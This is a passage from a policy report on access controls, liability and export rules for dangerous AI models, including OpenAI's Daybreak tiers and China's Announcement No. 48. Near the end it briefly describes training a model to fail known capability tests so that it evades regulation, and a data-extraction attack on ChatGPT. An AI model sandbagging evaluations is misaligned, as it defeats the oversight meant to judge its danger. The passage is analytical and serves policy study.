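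Once work begins, the provider logs the team's requests and checks that they fit the stated purpose. If someone on the team starts probing a bank's network, the provider can close the account. It can also withdraw an ability from every customer if the ability turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

None of this works if customers can alter the model or build their own copy. Shevlane reviewed ways of protecting a model that runs on the customer's machine, such as encrypting the weights so that using them requires a secret key, but thought this would be difficult. In practice, structured access nearly always means running the model on servers the customer doesn't control.

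### Current schemes for security work

OpenAI runs a scheme of this kind for people who defend computer systems. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, and now has two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

To get Blue access, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid account and sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the identity check, which covers a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Organisations apply separately and may have to describe their security work. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the potential benefit to wider security. A contract does not guarantee access, and customers may not resell their access or use it on systems they are not authorised to test.

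Red access permits far more than Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of requests about advanced attacks, such as getting past a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red customers, completed 95.0%. Blue access mostly stops filters from blocking routine defensive work, so in practice anyone who needs to write attacks needs Red access.

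In August OpenAI offered both tiers to individuals as well as organisations. By late November individuals could no longer apply for Red. Even Red customers needed separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber, which accepts requests only from internet addresses OpenAI has approved.

A customer can easily lose access. OpenAI withdraws it from individuals who remove their security key, and they must reapply with no guarantee of approval. When OpenAI found a fault in its own verification process, it removed the affected users and told them to reapply. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Judge Fletcher objected to encryption licences partly because no court could review a refusal. A customer whom OpenAI refuses is in a similar position, except that the First Amendment does not bind a private company.

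### Current schemes and proposals for biology

OpenAI is stricter about biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications only from organisations, which must show a research purpose that fits their mission and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund. If somebody uses the customer's login in breach of the terms and a third party sues, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs.

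OpenAI at first gave GPT-Rosalind, a more capable biology model, to selected companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), they had to be doing legitimate research, working to improve human health and maintaining strong security. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a further programme for vetted developers and governments working on defences against biological threats. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement. They request the application form through their account representative, so a small laboratory without a representative cannot request one.

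Besides these general models, scientists use specialised tools that predict the shape of a protein or design a new one, and no one controls access to most of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Another study it cites rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

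*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels. A model that predicts whether two proteins will bind is at level 1, and anyone may download it. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses and checked against new laboratory results is at level 4. To download it, a scientist would have to prove their identity, show some record in science and document a specific project, for instance with a grant letter or a call to a colleague.

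Hosted access lowers the requirements by one level, because the host can watch what users do. The scientist would need a good reason, but not a specific project, to use the level 4 model on someone else's server, and anyone could use a level 2 model that way. This gives developers a reason to host their tools, since they can serve more people with fewer checks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the charity that published the framework, says it plans to build a demonstration platform.

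*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that universities and companies vouch for their own researchers, much as banks must check their customers. It favors checking people because nobody can reliably tell from a new protein's sequence whether it is dangerous. The model's host would still screen results, but mainly to see whether they fit the user's stated purpose. Someone working on a flu vaccine has good reason to generate proteins that resemble a virus, but someone who claimed to study mitochondria would have to explain them to a human reviewer.

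All hosts would share a list of users who broke the rules, so those users could not move to another provider. An institution that repeatedly vouched for such people could lose access for its entire staff. This would give institutions a strong incentive to check the people they vouch for, perhaps too strong, since it would also discourage a university from sponsoring an outsider whose work it does not know.

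### Five ways to divide a hundred places

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company hosts a model that can write working attacks on software. The company can properly supervise 100 customers, but 200 apply. Each misuse would cost society $50 million.

| Applicants | Number | Would pay | Benefit to society from one place | Chance of misuse | Net value of one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
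| Banks and technology firms | 60 | $500,000 | $1 million | 0.2% | +$0.9 million |
| Hospitals and water companies | 80 | $50,000 | $4.5 million | 1% | +$4 million |
| Independent researchers | 50 | $20,000 | $3 million | 2% | +$2 million |
| Criminals posing as businesses | 10 | $800,000 | None | 100% | −$50 million |

The criminals offer the most, while the hospitals offer much less than their places are worth because most of the benefit goes to patients, who don't pay for it.

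If the company sells the places to the highest bidders, all the criminals and banks get places before any hospital does. If it accepts the first hundred applications instead, the criminals and the big firms with staff to fill in forms get in on the first morning. Independent researchers, who follow such news, take the remaining places, and the hospitals hear about the scheme too late.

The other three rules begin with a check that catches nine of the ten criminals. The tenth passes because its forged papers make it look like a rich private hospital. If the seller then favors the applicants who pay most, this criminal gets access, along with the banks and 39 real hospitals and water companies. If a government list puts essential services first, the criminal still gets access, but so does every real hospital and water company. A lottery gives each of the 191 applicants who pass the check the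 same chance, about 52%.

| Rule | Banks and technology firms | Hospitals and water companies | Independent researchers | Criminals | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | −$326 million |
| First come, first served | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 | −$386 million |
| Vetting by the seller | 60 | 39 | 0 | 1 | +$160 million |
| Government list | 19 | 80 | 0 | 1 | +$287 million |
| Lottery among the qualified (average) | 31.4 | 41.9 | 26.2 | 0.5 | +$222 million |

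The check adds more value than the ranking. An auction held after the same check would give the same result as vetting by the seller, so the check alone is worth $486 million. Replacing the seller's ranking with the government's adds another $127 million. But if each misuse cost only $1 million, the check would add about $49 million and the better ranking about $143 million. For mildly dangerous models, it may be better to spend less effort on catching criminals and more on getting the model to hospitals.

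The government's good result also assumes that officials rank applicants by how much they would benefit the public. If officials instead start with the firms that lobby hardest, they may well serve the same customers as the seller would. The list then produces $160 million, less than the lottery. On these figures, the list has the higher expected value only if officials have more than about a 49% chance of ranking well.

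A lottery would also let researchers test whether access does any good. In 2008 Oregon used one to offer places in its health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and economists learned a lot by comparing the winners with the losers. With a lottery for security teams, researchers could compare the number of break-ins between teams that won access and teams that didn't. It would look odd, though, to turn away the hospital that runs a region's only emergency department because it lost a lottery.

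All this assumes that the company can supervise no more than 100 customers. Every honest applicant in the example is worth admitting, so a company that could supervise 190 customers as well as it supervises 100 would have no reason to ration. It should probably hire more supervisors before it tries to perfect the queue.

### What carries over from kidney exchange

Nearly every country forbids the sale of kidneys, yet doctors and economists have found a way to allocate more of them without payment. Suppose Ana wants to give a kidney to her husband, but her blood type is A and his is B. If another couple has a type B donor and a type A patient, the two couples can swap kidneys, like the couples in Roth and Wang's survey.

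In *Kidney Exchange* (2004), Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver showed how a central clearing house could find kidney swaps among many patient-donor pairs, including swaps that involve several pairs at once. They designed the procedure so that no pair could do better by misreporting its preferences. More than a thousand Americans a year now get a kidney through exchange.

This is good evidence that banning the sale of a good need not leave it to chance or to whoever has the best connections. It also shows that money can stay in part of the system, since insurers pay the surgeons although nobody pays for the kidney. OpenAI's rules are somewhat similar, in that customers pay to use the model but cannot buy a place in the scheme.

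A large shared pool helps in both cases. A hospital that looks for swaps only among its own patients finds few, and a company that vets applicants using only its own records cannot know whether another company has removed one of them. The shared list that Feldman and colleagues propose would give companies that information.

Kidney exchange also guards against broken promises. No court will force a person to give up a kidney, so if Ana's husband received his first, she could refuse to donate hers. Surgeons therefore usually operate on everyone in a small swap at the same time. An AI provider can't do the equivalent, but it can limit a new customer's permissions at first and expand them after some months of good conduct.

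Allocating AI access is closer to allocating kidneys from people who have died than to kidney exchange. In an exchange, each patient brings a donor whom another patient needs, but a hospital that wants a hacking model has nothing to trade with the other applicants. American hospitals allocate kidneys from deceased donors by a published system of points for things like time on the waiting list.

Vetting applicants is also much harder than matching patients, because a laboratory can test a patient's blood but nobody can test an applicant's intentions. Patients have no reason to fake their results, while the worst applicants have the most reason to lie. A poor match mostly hurts the patient, but a bad decision about access hurts people who never applied. The economists' methods can therefore help to rank honest applicants, but they do little to identify the dishonest ones, who the example suggests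 pose most of the danger.

### Making developers insure

Licensing requires somebody to judge every applicant. A price-based alternative would let developers release what they like, as long as they can pay for any harm that results. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal of this kind in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*.

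One proposal is modelled on nuclear liability law, under which a plant's owner pays for any damage the plant causes, even if the owner did nothing wrong. Lawmakers would define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A developer who released model weights, or let somebody steal them, would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe that followed, whoever caused it. The developer could no longer avoid liability by blaming an unknown person who had removed the safeguards.

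Developers would also have to buy insurance, and releasing weights without it would be a serious crime. Insurers would charge more for models with greater biological ability. Developers would then have a reason to hire good outside testers, because a convincing result would lower their premiums.

Requiring insurance fills the gap that Shavell found in lawsuits. For the developer with $2 billion and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, full insurance would cost at least $1 billion, far more than the damages it could expect to pay. If releasing the weights is worth less to the developer than the premium, it will keep them on its own servers even without a ban.

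Gopal and colleagues would allow a cap on liability, as American law does for nuclear plants. A cap of $10 billion would reduce the fair premium to $100 million and leave the public to bear the other $900 million of expected loss. The cap would make insurance easier to find, but it would heavily subsidize the riskiest releases.

Later writers have developed both halves of the idea. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the nuclear model closely. It would make the developer alone liable, up to a limit, and require insurance. Part of the reason for requiring insurance is that insurers would inspect developers and press them to be careful. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe, by adding punitive damages to smaller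 cases. Suppose a model will probably cause $100 million of ordinary harm and also carries $1 billion of expected harm from disasters too big for anyone to pay for. Courts could then add $10 to every $1 of ordinary damages. This only works if the dangerous model causes smaller accidents first, and a model that helps a terrorist make a virus may cause none.

Compulsory insurance has the same weakness as a tax on release, because nobody knows the odds of a disaster. If the chance of the $100 billion disaster is 0.1% instead of 1%, the fair premium is $100 million instead of $1 billion, and insurers have no past cases from which to judge which figure is right. If every insurer refuses to cover a model, the requirement effectively bans its release. If insurers underestimate the risk, a developer can release a model recklessly for a modest fee. Insurance would probably work better for models that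 might cause large but familiar losses, such as a wave of fraud, than for models that might cause a pandemic.

Insurance also does nothing for the hospital that can't afford a place. It deals with whether a developer should release a model to everyone, but doesn't settle who should get access to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

### Favouritism, small users, cost and leaks

A company that controls access can favour its friends and shut out its rivals. OpenAI seems uneasy about this. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that the company should not be the sole judge of who gets its tools. In practice, OpenAI still decides, just as Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

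Shevlane replies that a government or an independent body could set the rules instead. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people think. Publishing it lets each person use the model but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it. The powerful may also gain most, just as cheap handcuffs benefit the police because they have the legal authority to arrest people. Both points are fair, but neither helps a firm that a provider has refused for a bad reason. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to somebody outside the company would help, and none of these requires releasing the model.

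Small users may also find it harder to get access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined its security programme by April. Eight were banks or investment firms, the rest were technology and security companies, and none was a hospital or a water company. People interviewed by Carter and Butchello said that legitimacy checks tend to favour rich, established institutions over new and poor ones, particularly in developing countries. Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves because they fear that someone who dislikes their research will cut their funding.

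OpenAI has tried to address this with funding. In April it offered security teams $10 million of free use. In a plan published that month, it promised to include hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support. The training may matter more than the discount, since a water company with one computer technician might not know how to use a hacking model even if it were free.

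Another answer is to reserve places, as economists proposed for ventilators and vaccines during the Covid pandemic. In the example, suppose the company fills 60 places by lottery from the applicants that look like hospitals and water companies, and the other 40 from everyone else who passed the check. The average result is $256 million, better than under the simple lottery, and about 18 independent researchers still get in. There is less to lobby for because nobody has to rank one hospital above another.

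Vetting costs little compared with the harm from a very dangerous model. Checking all 200 applicants at $5,000 each would cost $1 million, and the check in the example is worth $486 million. But $1 million is a lot for a university laboratory that has built a protein tool and wants to share it. Carter and Butchello report that such laboratories often lack the staff to maintain even a simple registration scheme. A shared platform could vet applicants for many laboratories if a funder paid for it.

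Vetting also takes time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a limited time to use advanced AI before attackers get something similar. If so, a careful three-month check could use up much of the benefit. It makes sense to approve well-known hospitals quickly and spend the time on unfamiliar applicants, although that brings back some of the bias against newcomers.

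Licensed access can also leak. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests how models respond to risky biology questions, warns that approved users may share their logins, that impostors may fool the checks, and that proof of identity does not reveal intent. Security keys make sharing harder, logs may reveal some of the remaining misuse, and the provider can close a leaked account.

A provider can cut off a customer's hosted access, but it can't recall leaked weights. If 100 companies each hold a copy of the weights, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing it, the chance that at least one copy leaks within a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With five holders it is about 5%. Rationing can therefore work fairly well for hosted access even with many customers, but a licence to hold dangerous weights makes sense only for a few organisations with very good security.

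## Where to draw the line between permitted and forbidden models

A law that bans the release of dangerous weights, or lets only a few organisations hold them, has to specify which weights it covers. Courts can usually judge a dangerous act by the damage it caused, but that is too late once weights are public. Developers also want to know, before they pay to train a model, whether they may sell it.

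Nobody can tell how dangerous a model is by inspecting its weights, so most tests measure something that tends to accompany danger. Any such proxy catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and it usually becomes less accurate over time. LawAI, a legal research group, warned in comments on a draft Californian report about AI policy that regulators may learn that the large models above a threshold are harmless, while better methods make models below it as capable as the ones it was meant to catch.

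### What a test could measure

The most common test is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, this is six times the number of parameters (roughly, weights) the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

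The developer knows how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and a very large run is hard to hide because it occupies a very large data centre. But the amount of computation doesn't measure what the model can do. LawAI lists several ways to get more ability from less training, such as better algorithms, distillation, and letting a finished model spend more computing time on each answer.

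Parameter count is even easier to check, since anyone who has the file can count the parameters. But many large models use only a small part of the network for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only about 95 billion of them for each token. By the rule of thumb, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached that total. The model is therefore above a line at two trillion parameters but is thought to be below a line at 10²⁶ operations.

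A test of measured capability fits the argument from danger most closely, because it measures whether the model can help someone make a virus or break into a network. But nobody can run it until the model exists. It is also slow, its results depend on how hard the testers try, and somebody has to decide what counts as failing. Small changes in wording can greatly affect that decision, as Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold showed.

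A ranking only compares models with each other, so a ban on the top ten would cover ten models even if none were dangerous, and only ten if the top fifty all were. It would also stop covering older models as newer ones pushed them down the list. That suits a hacking model, since engineers will eventually fix the flaws it exploits, but not a model that can help design a pathogen, which will be just as dangerous when it ranks thirtieth.

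The last two tests depend on what the developer built the model for and how it is delivered, not on its strength. The purpose test, which the British offence on abuse-image generators uses, works for single-purpose products but catches hardly any general-purpose models. The delivery test treats a model differently depending on whether the customer rents it, receives a private copy or downloads a public one. Delivery is easy to observe and matters a lot for whether anyone can undo a mistake, but a dangerous model and a translation program can be delivered in the same way.

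### The American control on closed weights

The United States added a compute test to its export controls in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the list of controlled goods. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), this would have been the first American export control on weights.

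The entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking*, 2025). BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send such weights to any country. It exempted most transfers to companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. For companies headquartered elsewhere, BIS would refuse a licence by default.

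A Brazilian bank that wanted its own copy was therefore in much the same position as a Chinese one. The Brazilian bank could still rent the model, because BIS's conditions for approved data centres did not restrict hosted access. The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained on machines subject to American export rules, and to versions retrained later.

Publishing weights, by contrast, required no licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the rule did not inhibit open-weight publication "in any way". BIS had considered the risk but held that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, a critical essay. The NTIA had not recommended restrictions the year before either.

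As a result, a developer needed permission to give a model's weights to one bank in Brazil but not to publish them for the whole world. If the purpose was to prevent catastrophic misuse, this is backwards. The best defence of the rule is that in early 2025 the owners of the strongest models mostly did not want to publish them. Their weights were more likely to leave the country through private deals and foreign data centres, which the rule covered. This defence weakens as open models catch up with the strongest closed ones.

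BIS had partly anticipated that. It exempted a closed model from control if training it took fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, since foreigners could download a better one.

The idea is sensible, but the rule as drafted used training operations to measure ability. Chinese developers have since trained strong open models with relatively few operations. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the American threshold of 10²⁶, yet Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026. On a literal reading, such a model would not have freed any closed model from control, because the number of operations needed to match it was already below the threshold. An American company with a closed model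 no better than Kimi K3 could still have needed a licence because it had trained its model less efficiently.

The clause was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In May 2026, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.

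BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a statement in the new regulation that the old one "has never been enforced". The American experience can therefore help in judging how to draft a threshold, but it does not show whether a threshold at 10²⁶ would have kept weights from anyone.

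The regulation that removed the control on weights mainly restricts remote use of advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export. The exemption for hosted models rests on a similar distinction between a service and a transfer, so it may also be withdrawn.

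No general American test for weights has replaced 4E091. To restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, the Commerce Department named them in a letter, a method that is precise but gives developers no warning. The government's voluntary review of new models also distinguished them by mode of delivery, leaving out open-weight models. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told AI companies in August that they were considering whether to include them.

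### China's Announcement No. 48

China has proposed wider controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six of these that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

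Models fall into the prohibited group mostly because of their purpose. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes entries for AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical systems, and for AI agents made for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure. An agent is a program that carries out a series of tasks without a person directing each step. Another entry covers models trained on data that China classes as core.

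The licensed group is defined more by performance. It includes tools that search for software flaws, agents that meet set standards, some chip designs, voice recognition, and translation between Chinese and minority languages. A sensitive purpose can lower the threshold. A system for detecting AI-generated media needs a licence if it is at least 98% accurate, but the draft would ban its export at 95% if it is mainly for protecting China's cross-border data.

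The division between finding flaws and writing attacks is harder to apply because security teams often write a working attack to prove that a flaw matters, and a model like Mythos Preview can do both. The draft's technical thresholds for each entry may help, but the same model could still be on both lists.

For large general models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

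- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the abandoned American rule.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model met the compute test and that only four released since mid-2024 met the parameter test: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The parameter test therefore covers models that the compute test does not yet cover in China, where developers are short of chips. It will soon cover many more. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others already have models near or above one trillion parameters, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion.

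The third test is the vaguest. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, but does not name any. A model can meet the test on overall performance, specialised ability, number of uses, safety or training efficiency. A developer could therefore need a licence because its model is efficient to train and widely used, or because the model ranks among the ten safest in the world.

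#### What the draft leaves out

Whether a developer needs an export licence depends largely on how the model reaches a foreign customer. The commerce ministry has said that no licence is needed for customers abroad to use a restricted model through an app, a website or a direct connection to the developer's servers. The same applies to a "lightweight" version that runs on the customer's own device, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" (National Law Review, 2026). Installing the full model on servers abroad counts as an export, even if customers see only its answers. A developer that owns those servers may qualify for an automatic licence.

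Technology that is already public is exempt. The exemption does not cover the first release of a new model, because the model is not public until the developer publishes it. The draft instead offers automatic licensing for open-source releases of restricted models, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that such exports could go ahead upon registration. Automatic licensing is not available for technology on the prohibited list.

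Like the American rule, the draft treats a worldwide release more leniently than a private sale to one foreign hospital. ChinaTalk's reading of the motives helps explain this. It thinks the controls on leading models mainly aim to protect intellectual property, and argues that publishing weights has won Chinese companies trust and customers around the world. A government with those aims has good reason to monitor private deals and allow free releases. The ministry itself warns of non-state groups or malicious organisations acquiring AI that writes malicious code, which fits the prohibited list much better than the size thresholds.

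Even so, with an automatic licence, unlike the American exemption, officials would learn of a release before it happened and could later make approval less automatic.

#### The duty to register

One part of the announcement took effect at once, on 16 October. A company must now register with the ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, and this includes exports that were already under way on that date. Registration applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. National Law Review describes registration as a filing rather than a request for approval. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases.

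Registration does not seem to have stopped much so far. Within a week, a state media account reported that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then published models and licensed them abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

The public comment period ended on 15 November. Akin still described the catalogue as a proposal on 20 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The thresholds could still change. Meanwhile, developers have a reason to publish large models quickly, since models published before the rules will be exempt.

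### Selling the company instead of the model

A buyer who cannot obtain a model's weights may be able to buy the company that owns them. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that China's commerce ministry examined the deal and that the state planning agency then led a security review that resulted in its reversal.

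China relied on its powers over investment in that case. Announcement No. 48 covers the same situation under export law by treating a change of ownership or control as an export of the technology. Such a sale already requires registration if it involves a listed technology. Under the final catalogue it would need a licence, even if the company moved to Singapore first.

A ban on selling a company covers the engineers' knowledge of how to build the next model, which a ban on transferring files does not. But it is a much blunter restriction, because it also prevents founders and investors from selling their shares to a foreign buyer who may care more about the company's customers than its code.

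Determined buyers can instead hire the engineers one by one or take a minority stake. National Law Review points out that a minority investment that changes neither the owner nor the "actual controller" would not by itself require registration. The announcement does not define actual control, so investors who want a board seat or a veto over major decisions cannot be sure whether their investment must be registered.

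### Four models under the same tests

The tests give conflicting results when applied to real models. The table applies each test to four models from the first half and summer of 2026: Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It ignores the models' countries of origin and treats the tests as if a single country had adopted them all.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
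|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations | No | No | No | Not public |
| At least two trillion parameters | Yes | No | No | Not public |
| World top ten | Yes, for coding | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Yes |
| General ability | Close to the best | About six months behind | About eight months behind | Among the best at release |
| Built for a harmful purpose | No | No | No | No |
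| Weights available to download | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The comparisons of ability come from Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, which reports that Kimi K3 topped a major coding ranking, ahead of Fable 5, and that American government testers estimated how far the other two Chinese models lagged.

A law that used only the 10²⁶ test would miss all three Chinese models, including one that beat Fable 5 at coding. A threshold of two trillion parameters would cover Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.2, which the government's testers thought was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro might or might not make a top ten ranked by overall ability, but they have a better chance of making one ranked by usage. Mondaq reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that connects customers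 to many models.

A model's general ability also differs from how dangerous it is. Fable 5 would come near the top of almost any ranking of general ability, yet Anthropic placed it below CB-2, its threshold for help with new biological weapons. A ban based on rank would therefore cover Fable 5, but a ban on transferring models that reach CB-2 would not. The last two rows don't help identify which of the four models is dangerous, because none has a harmful purpose and three are open because their developers chose to make them so.

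Each test also gives developers a way out.

| Test | When anyone can apply it | How a developer could design around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Stop just below the line, or distil a stronger model |
| Parameter count | Before training | Build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters |
| Ranking | After outsiders have tried the model | Publish the weights before anyone has ranked it |
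| Measured capability | After training | Teach the model to fail the known tests |
| Intended use | At any time | Describe the product as general-purpose |
| Mode of delivery | At the time of transfer | Switch to whichever form of delivery is exempt |

Some of these tricks hurt the developer. A developer that stops training early gets a worse model, and one that keeps its model off every ranking loses publicity. Cutting a model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion probably does the developer little harm, so the parameter threshold is the easiest of the numerical tests to avoid.

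The ranking test is harder to apply to open releases. A model usually gets a rank after people have used it, so if a developer publishes the weights on the first day, there may be no ranking yet. The test works better when a developer offers hosted access for some months before selling copies.

Measured capability is different because a developer can avoid the ban by removing the dangerous ability, which is what the law should want. For example, it can remove material about viruses from the training data, so that the model can't help anyone make one. But a developer could also cheat by training the model to answer as if it lacked the ability, which a buyer may be able to restore by retraining. Testers can check for this by retraining the model themselves, although that makes the test slower and more expensive.

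### Precision and ease of use

The only accurate test is expensive, so it makes sense to screen models with the cheaper ones first. Regulators can use a count of operations to choose which models to examine properly, and use the examination to decide which ones the law forbids. If the count wrongly flags a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money but not the product.

The difficulty is deciding how low to set the first line. In a hypothetical example, suppose that developers produce 1,000 new models a year, of which five are dangerous, that a full examination costs $3 million and is always accurate, and that each dangerous model that goes unexamined causes an expected $1 billion of harm.

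| Which models testers examine | Number | Cost of tests | Dangerous models missed | Tests plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those above 10²⁶ operations | 30 | $90 million | 3 | $3.09 billion |
| Those above 10²⁵ operations | 150 | $450 million | 1 | $1.45 billion |
| All of them | 1,000 | $3 billion | 0 | $3 billion |

The lower line is the cheapest here, and remains so as long as the expected harm from each missed model is between $180 million and $2.55 billion. Below that range, the higher line is enough. Above it, the government should test every model. A line that triggers only a test can therefore be much lower than one that triggers a ban, because 150 models a year would be far too many to ban.

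This weighs against the way BIS used its threshold. Once a model crossed 10²⁶ operations, BIS applied a presumption of refusal to most of the world's companies without examining what the model could do. China's draft is more flexible because crossing a line leads to a licence application, but it does not say that officials will test the model for danger before they decide.

Any numerical line also needs regular revision. In answers to reporters reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Chinese ministry promised to take technology off the list once it is no longer advanced. That would deal with harmless models above the line, but regulators would still have to lower the line or add another test to cover small models that become dangerous below it.

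Any line based on size will miss specialised tools. The drug-discovery program that listed 40,000 toxins did so in only a few hours, and its training was tiny compared with a large chatbot's. For tools like this, a law has to name the dangerous function. China's draft does so in its section on biology, which would prohibit the export of certain techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, whatever the size of the project. A list of functions takes expert knowledge to write and misses any danger its writers did not foresee, but it directly covers what people are worried about.

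## Whether a ban on selling data should reach the models trained on it

A government can also control a model because of the data it was trained on, regardless of the model's size or ability. China's draft would do this for some models, while American law mostly restricts the data and not the models trained on it. The better approach depends on why the data should not be sold.

Anyone who buys a hospital chain's patient records can find out which of their neighbours have HIV. A rival state can use a log of phone locations around a naval base to work out when ships leave and which sailors have gambling debts. Laboratory results showing which mutations help a flu virus spread between mammals contain no personal information, but a model trained on them could learn to predict which new mutations would have the same effect.

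Some datasets raise more than one of these concerns. A large collection of genomes, for example, reveals information about people and their relatives, and it also interests foreign governments.

### How a model passes data on

A model sometimes reproduces its training data word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages it had memorised. With about $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages, some containing people's contact details.

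More often, a model learns patterns from the records but cannot reproduce the records themselves. Suppose a broker holds health records on a million Americans, and the law forbids it from selling them to an insurer in China. The broker instead uses the records to train a model in the United States that estimates a person's future medical costs, and sells the insurer the weights.

If the model cannot reproduce the records, the patients have lost little privacy. But if the ban was meant to stop Chinese companies from building better products with American data, it has achieved almost nothing. A ban on selling the flu results that exempted models trained on them would be even less effective, because a buyer who wants to design a virus would rather have a model that applies the results than the results themselves.

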